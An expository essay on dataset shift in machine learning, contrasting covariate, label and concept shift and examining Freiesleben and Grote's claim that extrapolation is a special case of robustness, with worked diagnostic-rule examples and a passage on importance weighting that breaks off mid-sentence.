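# Robustness and extrapolation in machine learning: covariate shift, label shift and which relationships must stay fixed

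## Inputs, targets and the ways their distribution can change

In supervised learning, a developer fits a model to examples whose correct answers are known. Each example pairs an input, X, with a target, Y, and the developer wants a function f that correctly predicts Y from a new X. Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, give the example of email, where X is the text and metadata of a message and Y is the label "spam" or "not spam". In medicine, X might be a patient's symptoms, perhaps with age and a few test results, and Y whether the patient has a certain disease.

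To judge f, the developer picks a loss function ℓ, which scores how bad a prediction is given the true answer. The expected error of f is its average loss over the whole population of cases:

$$R_p(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim p}\,[\,\ell(Y, f(X))\,]$$

The letter p stands for the joint distribution of X and Y, which gives the probability of every combination of symptoms and diagnosis. If the loss is 1 for a wrong diagnosis and 0 for a right one, the expected error R_p(f) is the probability of a wrong diagnosis. Nobody has the whole population, so developers minimise the average loss on the training cases instead, which *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, presents as a practical stand-in for the expected error. Developers then check f on test cases that played no part in choosing it, and the average loss on those cases is an unbiased estimate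 of R_p(f).

That estimate is for p, and it applies to next year's patients only if they also come from p. Most of machine learning assumes this by default. The deployment distribution, q, produces the cases on which people actually use the model. When q differs from p, the relevant risk is R_q(f), and Grote and colleagues point out that statistical learning theory offers no guarantee about it. Storkey and Sugiyama note in *Mixture Regression for Covariate Shift* that the assumption that p and q are the same is commonly violated in practice. Any difference between p and q is called dataset shift, and Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues consider it present in most practical applications in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*.

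### Two ways to write one distribution

One can build up the probability of a given combination of symptoms and diagnosis in either order:

$$P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y \mid X) = P(Y)\,P(X \mid Y)$$

In the first product, P(X) is how common each pattern of symptoms is among patients. P(Y|X), also called the predictor-target relationship, is the share of patients with a given pattern who have the disease. A doctor wants to know P(Y|X) because the symptoms are visible and the disease is not.

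In the second product, P(Y) is the prevalence of the disease, and P(X|Y) describes how often sick people cough or run a fever and how often healthy people do.

The products P(X)P(Y|X) and P(Y)P(X|Y) are equal, but they differ in which factors one might reasonably expect to stay fixed. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, call the first convenient where the inputs cause the target and the second convenient where the target causes the inputs. When a model predicts a disease from its symptoms, the target causes the inputs. If an infection becomes rarer, there is no obvious reason for the people who still catch it to cough less, so P(X|Y) is a natural candidate for the factor that stays fixed. When a model predicts lung disease from smoking history, the input causes the target, and P(Y|X) looks like the better candidate.

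### Three kinds of shift

The usual classification goes by which piece moves and which stays. ("Covariate" is the statistician's word for an input variable.)

| Name | What changes | What stays the same | Among patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X) | P(Y\|X) | Older people start coming to the clinic; the risk at each age and symptom pattern is what it was |
| Label shift | P(Y) | P(X\|Y) | The disease becomes rarer; the sick look as they did, and so do the healthy |
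| Concept shift | P(Y\|X) and P(X\|Y) | Neither of the two | The disease mutates and produces other symptoms |

All of these shifts arise in ordinary circumstances. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, a 2026 study of patient cohorts, traces covariate shift to different selection criteria and to pools of candidate patients that vary between countries and centres. Label shift often comes from how training data is collected. In *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs*, Damke and Hüllermeier (2025) give the example of a model trained on a case-control study, which recruits equal numbers of infected and healthy people, and then used on the general population, where infected people are a small minority.

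A change in the disease rate can come from covariate shift rather than label shift. If a clinic starts to serve an older district and the disease is more common in old age, prevalence rises even though the risk at every age is unchanged. Label shift almost always changes P(X) too, because fewer sick people means fewer coughs. With two classes, P(X) could stay the same only if sick and healthy people showed every symptom pattern at the same rates, and then the symptoms would be useless for prediction.

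As long as p and q can produce the same inputs and the same targets, every possible change is a covariate shift, a label shift or a concept shift. Covariate shift changes P(X) and keeps P(Y|X) fixed, while label shift changes P(Y) and keeps P(X|Y) fixed. Concept shift covers everything else, so it includes quite different kinds of change. One is a change in the definition of the target, as when doctors lower the blood-pressure reading at which they diagnose hypertension. Other concept shifts leave much of the structure intact. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) splits the inputs into two groups, x and z, and studies the case where the probability of the label given z changes while the distribution of x given both the label and z stays fixed. Such a change generally alters both P(Y|X) and P(X|Y) for the full set of inputs, but the relationship that stays fixed is still useful.

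The type of shift also depends on what the developer records. The cohort study lists unobserved prognostic factors, such as genomic alterations, among the causes of a changed relationship between patients' data and their outcomes. If the developer includes the alteration in X, and outcomes depend on it in the same way everywhere, the same difference between two hospitals becomes covariate shift. González and colleagues describe a similar case with labels. Ecologists who count plankton from photographs group many species into a few broad classes. When one species blooms, the mix of species in its class changes, and so P(X|Y) changes. If the ecologists had labelled each species separately, the bloom would have been label shift.

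### Why a change in prevalence changes P(Y|X)

It is tempting to think that label shift leaves the predictor-target relationship alone. Nothing has happened to the disease, after all, except that fewer people have it. Bayes' rule shows otherwise. For a symptom pattern x, with Y = 1 for sick and Y = 0 for healthy, the odds of disease are

$$\frac{P(Y{=}1 \mid x)}{P(Y{=}0 \mid x)} = \frac{P(x \mid Y{=}1)}{P(x \mid Y{=}0)} \times \frac{P(Y{=}1)}{P(Y{=}0)}$$

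Under label shift, the first ratio on the right stays fixed and the second changes, so the odds on the left change by the same factor for every x.

Suppose 90% of sick people and 10% of healthy people have a cough. A case-control study with 500 of each then contains 450 sick people and 50 healthy people with a cough, so the probability of disease given a cough is 90%. In a population of 10,000 where 1% are sick, 90 of the 100 sick people and 990 of the 9,900 healthy people have a cough, so the probability of disease given a cough is 90 out of 1,080, or a little over 8%. P(X|Y) is the same in the study and the population, but P(Y|X) is lower in the population by a factor of more than ten.

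Label shift normally changes P(Y|X), but not always. If a symptom pattern occurs only in sick people, the first ratio is infinite, and the pattern proves the disease at any prevalence above zero. González and colleagues construct an example in which every input determines its class, because positive and negative examples take values in non-overlapping intervals. Changing the proportions of the two classes then leaves both P(X|Y) and P(Y|X) unchanged, so the change counts as both label shift and covariate shift. To make it count only as label shift, they require that covariate shift also change P(X|Y). The definitions in the table allow a change to count as both, since there is nothing wrong with a change that preserves both relationships.

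González and colleagues observe that label shift doesn't change what it means to be a member of the positive class. It does change P(Y|X), the probability of the target given the input. The word "relationship" can refer to either the meaning or the probability.

### The same names for different things

The research literature also uses these names with other definitions. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) tried to settle the vocabulary in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, but a decade later González and colleagues still found it confusing. González and colleagues list eight names for label shift alone, including "prior probability shift" (their own choice), "target shift" and "global drift". Such synonyms do little harm, but it is worse when one name covers several different changes.

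The term "covariate shift" now has a mostly stable meaning, and *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) defines it as the table does. Storkey and Sugiyama, however, use the term for any case where training and test data come from different distributions.

Sources define "concept shift" differently. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, use it for any change in P(Y|X), and so does the 2026 cohort study. By that definition, the falling prevalence described above is a concept shift, because it takes P(Y|X) from 90% to 8%. Damke and Hüllermeier also require P(X) to stay the same. In their example, whether a newspaper classes an article as local or world news depends on where the newspaper is, even if the articles are the same. This requirement excludes most label shift, but it also excludes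 the mutated disease, which changes the symptoms seen in the clinic. *Dive into Deep Learning* uses the term for changes in the definitions of labels, and its example is the names for soft drinks, which vary by region in the United States.

Work on data streams often uses a different vocabulary, which distinguishes "real" drift from "virtual" drift. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) calls a change in P(Y|X) real, and calls a change in P(X) or in the class proportions virtual if the decision boundary stays valid. Label shift fits awkwardly into this scheme because it changes the class proportions and therefore, by Bayes' rule, also changes P(Y|X).

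The disagreement affects any claim that "the method works unless there is concept shift". If the term means any change in P(Y|X), the claim does not cover label shift, which has well-understood corrections, but it does cover it if the term means only changes that preserve neither conditional. From here on, "concept shift" has the narrower meaning given in the table, and a change in P(Y|X) from any cause is called "a change in P(Y|X)".

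### Inputs that become common and inputs that are new

Even when defined precisely, covariate shift covers two situations that a developer would want to distinguish. A hospital that trained its model on patients aged 20 to 90 may start treating more 80-year-olds, who are within the training range, or it may open a children's ward, whose patients are outside it.

The difference is whether the inputs lie within the support of the training distribution, which is the set of inputs the distribution can produce. If there are finitely many possible inputs, the support consists of those with probability above zero. For continuous measurements, any exact value typically has probability zero, so Chen and Xia use the general definition: x belongs to the support if every open region around x, however small, has positive probability. Having more 80-year-olds changes frequencies within the support, while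 four-year-olds lie outside it.

Support is a property of the distribution, not of the training set. A rare combination of symptoms in a 35-year-old may be missing from ten thousand records and still be within the support, because the distribution can produce it and it would appear with enough records. Changes in frequency within the support can still cause harm. González and colleagues note that a learning algorithm may find poor parameters for regions that the training data barely represent, and that those regions can later become prevalent. But more data from the same source would reveal the right answer for any region within the support.

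A training distribution does not determine P(Y|X) for inputs outside its support because, as Chen and Xia state formally, a distribution determines its conditional probabilities only up to sets of inputs to which it gives probability zero. If the training distribution contains no children, one could set the probability of disease in a coughing four-year-old to 5% or 95% without contradicting it. Saying that P(Y|X) "stays the same" for such inputs therefore relies on outside knowledge, such as how the disease works in children.

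Dive into Deep Learning describes a startup that had this problem while developing a blood test for a disease that mostly affects older men. The company had samples from patients, but healthy older men were hard to recruit, so it collected its healthy samples from students on a university campus. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels, diet and many other differences unrelated to the disease. The textbook calls this extreme covariate shift. That is correct if the blood measurements fully determine who is sick, because P(Y|X) is then the same everywhere and healthy older men are inputs that the training distribution could not produce. If the measurements leave some doubt, P(Y|X) changed as well, because every older man in the training data was sick, which is far from true of older men in general. P(X|Y) also changed, because the healthy people in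 the training data were students, while the healthy people who would take the finished test are mostly older men. By the table, this is concept shift, even though the disease itself did not change.

No method could cope with every shift. Dive into Deep Learning describes an extreme case in which the inputs at deployment are distributed exactly as in training, but every cat now counts as a dog and every dog as a cat. A perfect classifier becomes wrong every time, and nothing in the unlabelled images reveals the change. More generally, Damke and Hüllermeier note that whatever one learned from the training data is useless if the training and deployment distributions are completely unrelated. For a model to remain usable, something must stay fixed between the data that trained it and the data on which people use it. Covariate shift and label shift are two assumptions about what that is. The philosophers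 Timo Freiesleben and Thomas Grote addressed the same problem in 2023 when they argued that extrapolation requires a fixed P(Y|X) while robustness does not.

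## The argument that extrapolation is a special case of robustness

Machine learning researchers use the word "robustness" for many things. They may mean that tiny malicious changes to an image do not fool a classifier, that a diagnostic model still works in a hospital with different X-ray machines, or that the explanations people extract from a model do not depend on small details of its training. Freiesleben and Grote wanted one definition that covers all of these. They also had to rule out that robustness is just another name for a better-understood concept, such as extrapolation, because then there would be little point in defining it separately.

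### A definition with four parts

Freiesleben and Grote think it is too vague to call a machine learning model robust without saying what it withstands, because nobody can test a model against an unspecified range of situations. Their definition therefore has four parts. The robustness target is whatever must stay stable, usually the model's performance in deployment but sometimes its individual predictions or the explanations of them. The modifier is whatever changes, such as the deployment distribution, the training data or the settings of the learning algorithm. The domain is the set of changes to the modifier that count, and the tolerance is how much the target may change. The target is robust to the modifier if it stays within the tolerance for every change in the domain.

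Freiesleben and Grote put this into a formula in a note:

$$\text{for all } m \in \mathcal{D}_M: \quad d\big(T,\; T_{do(M)=m}\big) \le \alpha$$

T is the target, M the modifier, 𝒟_M the domain, α the tolerance, and d a measure of distance between two states of the target. The expression do(M)=m, which comes from Judea Pearl's work on causality, means that someone sets M to m rather than observing that M already equals m. For example, a model may do worse at hospitals with old scanners because those hospitals also see sicker patients, in which case replacing the scanners would not help. The definition does not require anyone to carry out the intervention, only that the target would stay stable if someone did.

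For example, the target might be the accuracy of a diagnostic model, the modifier the deployment distribution, the domain the patients of five particular hospitals, and the tolerance 5 percentage points. The model is then robust if its accuracy at each hospital is within 5 points of its accuracy in training. Every case in the domain has equal weight, so the model is not robust if it misses the tolerance at one hospital, even if hardly anyone uses it there. Freiesleben and Grote contrast this with uncertainty quantification, which weights scenarios by how likely they are and can therefore produce an optimistic result when a disaster is improbable.

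They let the user choose the domain and the tolerance. They suggest that a model that supports clinical decisions should have a lower tolerance than one that detects emails from fraudulent academic publishers. Grote and colleagues later based the domain on the changes one can reasonably expect in a given context, and the tolerance on how serious errors are there.

The causal language is heavier than some cases need. If the model f and the deployment distribution q are given, the accuracy of f on q is just a number that one can calculate. Freiesleben and Grote anticipate this objection. They answer that models run on physical machines, and that one can describe a purely mathematical dependence in causal terms even if this is more apparatus than the job requires. For the argument about extrapolation, a simpler formula will do. Writing A_q(f) for the accuracy of f on q, the model is robust over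 a set 𝒟 of deployment distributions if

$$|A_q(f) - A_p(f)| \le \alpha \quad \text{for all } q \in \mathcal{D}$$

### The argument itself

Freiesleben and Grote start from the usual geometric definition of extrapolation as prediction outside the region that the training data span, and concede that people disagree about how to draw that region. They also grant that extrapolation and robustness look alike, since both concern reliable predictions on data that may lie outside the training data.

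According to this argument, extrapolation differs from other robustness problems because the data change but the prediction task does not really change. The new inputs may come from the training distribution but be missing from the training set, or P(X) may have changed, which is covariate shift. In both cases, P(Y|X) must stay the same.

Robustness has no such requirement, and their whole support for this is a parenthesis that tells the reader to think of label shifts. They conclude that extrapolation is "at most" a sub-type of robustness, and that robustness is not a sub-type of extrapolation. Spelled out, the reasoning is roughly this:

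1. Extrapolation requires P(Y|X) to be the same in deployment as in training.
2. Label shift changes P(Y|X).
3. A model can be robust to label shift.
4. So robustness does not require a fixed P(Y|X), and some cases of robustness are not cases of extrapolation.

The requirement that P(Y|X) stay fixed is partly a stipulation, better understood as a statement of what people rely on when they extrapolate. It does not follow from the geometry, because an input far outside the training data can have any relationship to its target. Freiesleben and Grote themselves note that researchers also speak of extrapolating causal effects to new populations, which involves different assumptions.

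The claim about label shift also needs care, because Freiesleben and Grote define the term loosely. They count any difference in P(Y) between training and deployment as a label shift, whereas the standard definition also requires P(X|Y) to stay fixed. On their definition, the clinic that starts to serve an older district undergoes label shift even though P(Y|X) has not changed. Their own example, a coronavirus whose typical symptoms change as it mutates, also fails the standard definition, because P(X|Y) changes. The loose definition does little to weaken the argument, which needs only some label shifts to change P(Y|X). Nearly all label shifts under the standard definition do so.

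Freiesleben and Grote do not explain the words "at most", but there is a good reason for them, because not everything they call extrapolation fits into robustness to a changed deployment distribution. The exception is extrapolation to inputs that come from the training distribution and are merely missing from the training set. The deployment distribution is then the same as the training distribution, so the expected accuracy cannot have changed, and the model is trivially robust to the change in distribution, however badly it handles the missing inputs. One can still treat this as a robustness problem, but only with another modifier. How the test data were sampled would work, and elsewhere in their paper Freiesleben and Grote describe performance that is not robust to it.

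### The argument as a claim about sets

With covariate shift, the case that does involve a changed distribution, the argument becomes clearer if one writes down which distributions are allowed. Let 𝒞_p be the set of all deployment distributions that share the training distribution's P(Y|X):

$$\mathcal{C}_p = \{\, q : q(Y \mid X) = p(Y \mid X) \,\}$$

An extrapolation problem is a robustness problem whose domain 𝒟 lies inside 𝒞_p. (For inputs outside the training support, P(Y|X) has to come from outside knowledge.) Not every robustness problem is an extrapolation problem, because a robustness problem can have any domain, including one made up of label shifts, most of which lie outside 𝒞_p. Freiesleben and Grote describe this relation.

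The definition has the form "for all q in 𝒟", so a model that is robust over a set is also robust over every subset of it, with the same tolerance. If a model's accuracy is stable for all adult populations, it is stable for all populations of adults over 60. The reverse does not hold, because the model might fail on 30-year-olds.

Robustness implies good extrapolation only if the domain over which the model is robust includes the covariate shifts in question. The covariate shifts and label shifts of a training distribution p are different distributions, except for p itself and special cases such as inputs that fully determine the class, so a model can be robust over either set and fail on the other.

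### One symptom, two rules

For example, suppose 10% of patients in the training data are ill, and a certain symptom occurs in 80% of the ill and 20% of the healthy. Out of 1,000 patients, 100 are ill, and 80 of those have the symptom. Of the 900 healthy patients, 180 have it. So 80 of the 260 patients with the symptom are ill, which makes P(ill | symptom) about 31%. Of the 740 patients without the symptom, 20 are ill, which makes P(ill | no symptom) about 2.7%.

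One rule for diagnosing these patients always predicts "healthy" and is right for 90% of them. Another predicts "ill" if the patient has the symptom and "healthy" otherwise. It is right for the 80 ill patients with the symptom and the 720 healthy patients without it, or 80% of all patients. The only other fixed rules for a single yes-or-no symptom are "always ill" and "ill if no symptom", and both do much worse. "Always healthy" is the optimal rule in training because even a patient with the symptom is more likely to be healthy than ill.

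Here are two ways the distribution could change at deployment. Under the covariate shift, the share of patients with the symptom rises from 26% to 50%, while the probability of illness stays at 31% for patients with the symptom and 2.7% for those without it. Under the label shift, the share of patients who are ill rises from 10% to 50%, while the symptom still occurs in 80% of the ill and 20% of the healthy.

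| | Training | Covariate shift | Label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the symptom | 26% | 50% | 50% |
| Patients who are ill | 10% | 16.7% | 50% |
| P(ill \| symptom) | 31% | 31% | 80% |
| P(ill \| no symptom) | 2.7% | 2.7% | 20% |
| Accuracy of "always healthy" | 90% | 83.3% | 50% |
| Accuracy of "ill if symptom" | 80% | 64% | 80% |

The covariate-shift figures are averages over patients with and without the symptom. "Always healthy" is wrong for 31% of patients with the symptom and 2.7% of those without it. Each group contains half the patients, so the overall error rate is 16.7%. "Ill if symptom" makes the same errors among patients without the symptom, but it is wrong for 69% of patients with it, whose number has nearly doubled.

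With a tolerance of 5 points, "ill if symptom" is robust to the label shift. Its accuracy does not change at all, although P(ill | symptom) rises from 31% to 80%. It is an example of a rule that is robust while P(Y|X) changes, which Freiesleben and Grote's parenthesis left to the reader. The same rule loses 16 points under the covariate shift, so it is not robust there even though P(Y|X) stays fixed.

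The rule's accuracy stays exactly the same under label shift only because the example assumes it is right for 80% of both ill and healthy patients. If it were right for 90% of the ill and 80% of the healthy, its accuracy would rise from 81% to 85% as the share of ill patients rose from 10% to 50%, which is still within the tolerance. If it were right for 50% of the ill and 95% of the healthy, its accuracy would fall by 18 points over the same shift.

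The stability also depends on what one measures. Per 100 patients, "ill if symptom" misses 2 ill people and raises 18 false alarms in training. After the label shift it misses 10 ill people and raises 10 false alarms. The number of errors is the same, but if missing an ill person counts as five times as bad as a false alarm, the weighted error rises from 28 to 60. So the rule is robust if the target is accuracy and far from robust if the target is weighted error. One therefore has to name the target, as Freiesleben and Grote insist, before one can say whether the rule is robust to label shift.

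### Extrapolating perfectly without being robust

"Always healthy", by contrast, remains the optimal rule under the covariate shift. Patients with the symptom are as likely to be ill as before, so they are still more likely to be healthy than ill. Yet the rule's accuracy falls by 6.7 points, which exceeds the 5-point tolerance.

Loss can rise after a covariate shift even when a model makes the best possible use of the symptom. The crude rule ignores the symptom, so perhaps it isn't really extrapolating, but the same thing happens to a model that outputs the exact probability of illness for every patient, 31% with the symptom and 2.7% without. No predictor that sees only the symptom could do better, before or after the shift. A standard loss for probabilities is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for ill, 0 for healthy). For this model, the expected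 loss for a patient whose true probability is π is π(1 − π), or about 0.213 with the symptom and 0.026 without it. The average loss is therefore 0.075 in training and 0.120 after the shift, which is 60% higher, even though the model has learned the predictor-target relationship perfectly and carried it over to the new population without error.

In both cases, a fixed P(Y|X) determines what one should predict for each patient, but not how many patients are hard to predict. Patients with the symptom are hard to predict because nearly a third of them are ill and one cannot tell which ones from the symptom alone. When there are more of these patients, every sensible rule makes more mistakes.

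Freiesleben and Grote's claim that extrapolation is a sub-type of robustness is true in the sense that predicting under a fixed P(Y|X) is one of the situations in which someone might want a model to be robust. But a model that extrapolates as well as possible need not be robust, because extrapolating well means predicting correctly for the new inputs, while being robust means that performance hasn't changed much. The word "sub-type" obscures this difference, because it normally implies that every successful instance of the narrower thing is also a successful instance of the broader one.

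Freiesleben and Grote could fairly reply that they never claimed otherwise. They wanted to show that the concept of robustness does not reduce to that of extrapolation, and the difference between extrapolating well and being robust is further evidence for that. They could add that the 5-point tolerance was arbitrary. With a tolerance of 7 points, "always healthy" is robust to this shift, and with 5 points it is robust to any covariate shift that raises the symptom's frequency to no more than about 44%. All of this is correct, but it makes robustness under a fixed P(Y|X) depend on the numbers the user picks and on how hard the new patients are to classify, neither of which has anything to do with whether the model learned the right relationship.

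In *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning*, Carvalho, Jiménez Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) object that researchers mostly evaluate robustness to covariate shift with measures of task performance such as accuracy, which they think has no theoretical justification. They propose an approach based on what they call posterior agreement. The symptom example gives one reason to doubt accuracy as a measure of robustness. The fall from 90% to 83.3% looks like a defect in the model, but it is entirely due to the change in patients.

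A partial remedy is to compare models with one another. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, describe a measure called effective robustness. Researchers plot the accuracy of many models on shifted data against their accuracy on the original data. A curve fitted to these points predicts a model's shifted accuracy from its original accuracy, and the model's effective robustness is how far its actual shifted accuracy is above or below that prediction. If the new cases are harder for all the models, the curve already accounts for this, so the added difficulty doesn't count against any single model. However, the result depends on which models were used to fit the curve, and a hospital can't use it to decide whether 83.3% is good enough.

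### Stable but bad

Terrible predictions can also be stable. A rule that ignores the patient and tosses a fair coin is right half the time, regardless of the prevalence or how symptoms relate to illness. Its accuracy would stay at 50% even if every patient who counted as ill in the training data counted as healthy in deployment and vice versa. Under the formula, it is robust over every possible domain with a tolerance of zero.

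Freiesleben and Grote answer this by treating good performance on new data from the training distribution as necessary but not sufficient for robustness. They consider analyzing robustness meaningful only once a model performs well enough on such data. In their view, a model that already fails in training has more urgent problems than robustness. Ben Braiek and Khomh adopt the same condition.

But the condition does not follow from the definition. Freiesleben and Grote justify it by saying that a model which fits the training data poorly will most likely also perform poorly after a shift. That is probably true, but the definition counts a model that performs poorly both before and after the shift as stable. In the same passage, they describe robustness as relative to the model's initial state and the concept as generally applicable, which suggests that the coin does qualify as robust but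 that its robustness is unimportant.

In practice the two requirements work well together. If a model's training accuracy is at least a, and it is robust over a domain with tolerance α, its accuracy is at least a − α everywhere in that domain. With a minimum of 85% in training and a tolerance of 5 points, a clinic can count on 80%. The 85% minimum excludes the coin and "ill if symptom", which never reaches 85% but is a better rule than "always healthy" if illness becomes common. "Always healthy" passes the training test at 90%, although it never finds an ill patient. Freiesleben and Grote would presumably answer that the developer has chosen the wrong measure of success, a choice they treat as part of defining the task.

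A definition of robustness can also require good performance. *Robust Processing and Learning* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) does this for wireless communication and radar, where engineers have to choose a design without knowing the exact conditions it will meet. It measures performance by a score, with lower being better. Small changes in conditions may cause only small changes in the score, and the score must stay below a ceiling t under all the conditions considered. If t is an error rate of 20%, the coin fails everywhere, "always healthy" passes under the covariate shift and fails under the label shift, and "ill if symptom" does the reverse. This definition is more useful to someone deciding whether to use a model than one that only considers whether its accuracy has changed.

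Their condition on small changes is also finer than a single tolerance for the whole domain. It bounds the change in cost by a constant l times the size of the change in conditions, so a smaller l means greater robustness. In the symptom example, one can measure a covariate shift by how many percentage points the symptom's frequency moves. For each percentage point, the accuracy of "always healthy" changes by about 0.28 points and that of "ill if symptom" by about 0.67. "Always healthy" is therefore more than twice as robust to covariate shift in this sense, and the comparison doesn't require choosing a tolerance.

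Wang and colleagues still consider these conditions too permissive, because a decision that meets them, which they call "purely" robust, may be much worse than the best decision available. Their preferred definition compares the loss of a decision under changed conditions with the lowest loss that any decision could achieve under the true conditions. If we treat the training distribution as the true conditions, the benchmark is the 10% error of "always healthy". The error of "ill if symptom" is 10 percentage points higher even before anything changes, which makes its perfect stability under label shift less impressive.

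### When a model improves

A distance doesn't record the direction of a change, so a rise in accuracy from 90% to 96% counts as 6 points, the same as a fall to 84%. In the symptom example, if the symptom becomes rarer and only 5% of patients have it, the accuracy of "always healthy" rises to 95.9%. Under the formula with a 5-point tolerance, it is not robust to this shift, because its accuracy has risen by more than 5 points.

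Hardly anyone would call a rise in accuracy a failure, and later authors mostly count only losses. Grote and colleagues describe the tolerance as an acceptable loss of accuracy. Ben Braiek and Khomh call a model robust if changes in the input data do not degrade its performance below the permitted level. Wang and colleagues define both versions and say that one-sided robustness may be preferable where performance is what matters. In the formula, the one-sided version replaces the distance with max(0, A_p(f) − A_q(f)), which is zero whenever accuracy stays the same or rises. This is no longer a distance, because swapping p and q can change its value, but the rest of the definition does not require one.

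The two-sided version is still useful. Freiesleben and Grote wanted their definition to apply to predictions and explanations as well as performance, and it is often unclear which direction of change in a prediction or explanation would be better. If a bank's risk estimate for an applicant changes when someone alters the applicant's recorded gender, the change is a problem whether the estimate goes up or down. Wang and colleagues make a similar point about estimating an unknown quantity from contaminated data, where overestimates and underestimates are both errors. It is sensible to let the target determine the measure, and Freiesleben and Grote's definition permits this because it leaves the distance function open.

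Some common metrics do not settle the question. Ben Braiek and Khomh present a robustness score that divides accuracy on changed data by accuracy on the original data, with values nearer to 1 meaning greater robustness. "Always healthy" scores 0.93 under the covariate shift and 0.56 under the label shift, while "ill if symptom" scores 0.80 and 1. The coin always scores 1. A model whose accuracy improves on the changed data scores above 1, which could mean that it is less robust or more than robust, depending on how one reads the scale.

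Wang and colleagues show that, under one-sided robustness, if the ceiling t is high enough not to matter, the most robust decision is the one whose worst cost over all the conditions considered is lowest. Over the three distributions in the table, the worst accuracy of "always healthy" is 50% and that of "ill if symptom" is 64%, and the other two fixed rules do worse still. A cautious developer would pick "ill if symptom" and accept 10 points less accuracy in training. This developer is protecting against changes both inside and outside 𝒞_p. If covariate shift were the only worry, the choice would be "always healthy", whose accuracy never falls below 83.3% in that case.

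### What may change, and who may respond

Freiesleben and Grote's argument depends on allowing the relationship between inputs and targets to change, so it could fail under a narrower choice of modifier. Ben Braiek and Khomh adopt the account but mention only variations and changes in the input data. Read strictly, this would mean that the inputs change while the right answer for each input stays the same. P(Y|X) would then be fixed by definition, label shift would be excluded, and robustness of performance would cover much the same problems as extrapolation. Ben Braiek and Khomh don't seem to intend this, since their examples include gradual drift from changes in social behaviour and economic conditions, which can make the concepts a model has learned obsolete. But this strict reading shows that the asymmetry between robustness and extrapolation comes from a decision about the domain, and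 that someone who only changes the inputs will not observe it.

Definitions of robustness also differ on whether the model may change in response to a shift. Freiesleben and Grote distinguish testing a fixed model's robustness from improving it, and count retraining on new data as one way to improve it. Wang and colleagues call such retraining "adaptivity", and reserve "robustness" for a decision made in advance and not changed afterwards. In the symptom example, a clinic that notices the rise in illness could switch from "always healthy" to "ill if symptom" and get 80% accuracy instead of 50%. Whether this counts as robustness to label shift depends on which definition is used. The counterexample to requiring a fixed P(Y|X) holds under either definition, because "ill if symptom" keeps its accuracy without being changed.

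The strongest challenge to the general account is that, for predictions, some combinations of target, domain and tolerance are impossible for any useful model. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, cites Freiesleben and Grote's definition as a unified analysis and asks how much robustness is possible. For example, a model that labels a patient's temperature "fever" or "no fever" might be required to output "fever" for every temperature within 0.1 degrees of one it labels "fever". If it outputs "fever" at 40 degrees, it must also do so at 39.95, therefore at 39.9, and so on down to 36. Only a model that always outputs "fever" or never does can meet this requirement.

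Hornischer proves this for any model whose realistic inputs form a connected space, meaning that one can get from any input to any other by gradual changes without leaving the space. He then proves a more general result without that assumption, from four principles that each look reasonable:

- If a model shows a behaviour robustly, it shows that behaviour.
- Every trustworthy behaviour is robust.
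- For every trustworthy behaviour that the model does not show on all inputs, there is some input on which it robustly does not show it.
- If a behaviour is trustworthy, one can also trust that the model is not easily tricked into showing it when it currently does not.

Together they imply that only trivial behaviour, shown either always or never, can be trustworthy.

Hornischer considers three ways to understand robustness. In the first, the range is the same for every input, as with the 0.1 degrees. All four principles then hold and the notion becomes trivial, so he considers it too strong. In the second, each input has its own range, which may shrink towards nothing near the boundary between two answers. This notion is not trivial, but he considers it too weak because the range may be too small to be useful. The third is probabilistic and replaces the sharp cut-off with a gradual one.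 He thinks it is a promising start towards a notion between the other two. The second and third versions both give up the principle about inputs on which the model robustly does not show a behaviour.

This does not refute Freiesleben and Grote's definition, because they leave the choice of domain to the user and say that a universal domain makes little sense. But it does limit the user, who cannot demand both the same margin around every input and no change at all in the answer. Accuracy can still be robust, since few patients usually have a temperature within 0.1 degrees of the threshold, and changing the answer for them moves the average only a little. Freiesleben and Grote's claim about extrapolation concerns changes in the distribution of a whole population, so it can hold even where Hornischer's result rules out robustness for individual predictions.

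## Covariate shift: what a fixed P(Y|X) preserves

The symptom example showed that a covariate shift can raise the average error without changing the best prediction for any patient. The best prediction stays the same because it depends only on P(Y|X):

$$f^*(x) = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}[\,\ell(Y,a) \mid X = x\,]$$

Neither p(x) nor q(x) appears in this formula. The distribution of inputs matters only when one averages over patients. Let r_f(x) be the expected loss of a rule f on patients with symptoms x. With P(Y|X) fixed, r_f(x) is the same number before and after the shift, and the expected error in deployment is

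$$R_q(f) = \sum_x q(x)\, r_f(x)$$

(for continuous inputs, an integral replaces the sum). A covariate shift only changes how much each of these numbers counts.

### Weighting the training cases

The formula for R_q(f) also gives a way to estimate the deployment error without any labelled deployment cases. One multiplies and divides each term by p(x):

$$R_q(f) = \sum_x p(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\, r_f(x) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim p}\,[\,w(X)\,\ell(Y,f(X))\,], \qquad w(x) = \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

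The right-hand side is an average over training cases in which a case with input x counts w(x) times. Developers can estimate this ratio, called the importance weight, from unlabelled inputs alone. The derivation divides by p(x), so it works only if p(x) is positive wherever q(x) is. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (Zhang, Xie and Zhang, 2026) states the same condition for continuous inputs. If the training distribution cannot produce some kinds of deployment patients, there are no training cases of those kinds to count more heavily.

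In the symptom example, the share of patients with the symptom rises from 26% to 50%. Patients with the symptom get a weight of 0.50/0.26, or 1.92, and the others get 0.50/0.74, or 0.68. Among 1,000 training patients, the rule "always healthy" is wrong for 80 with the symptom and 20 without it. The weighted number of errors is 80 × 1.92 + 20 × 0.68, or about 167. That is 16.7% of 1,000, which matches the rule's error rate in deployment.

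Weighting costs precision, because the cases with large weights dominate the average. A common measure of the cost is the effective sample size:

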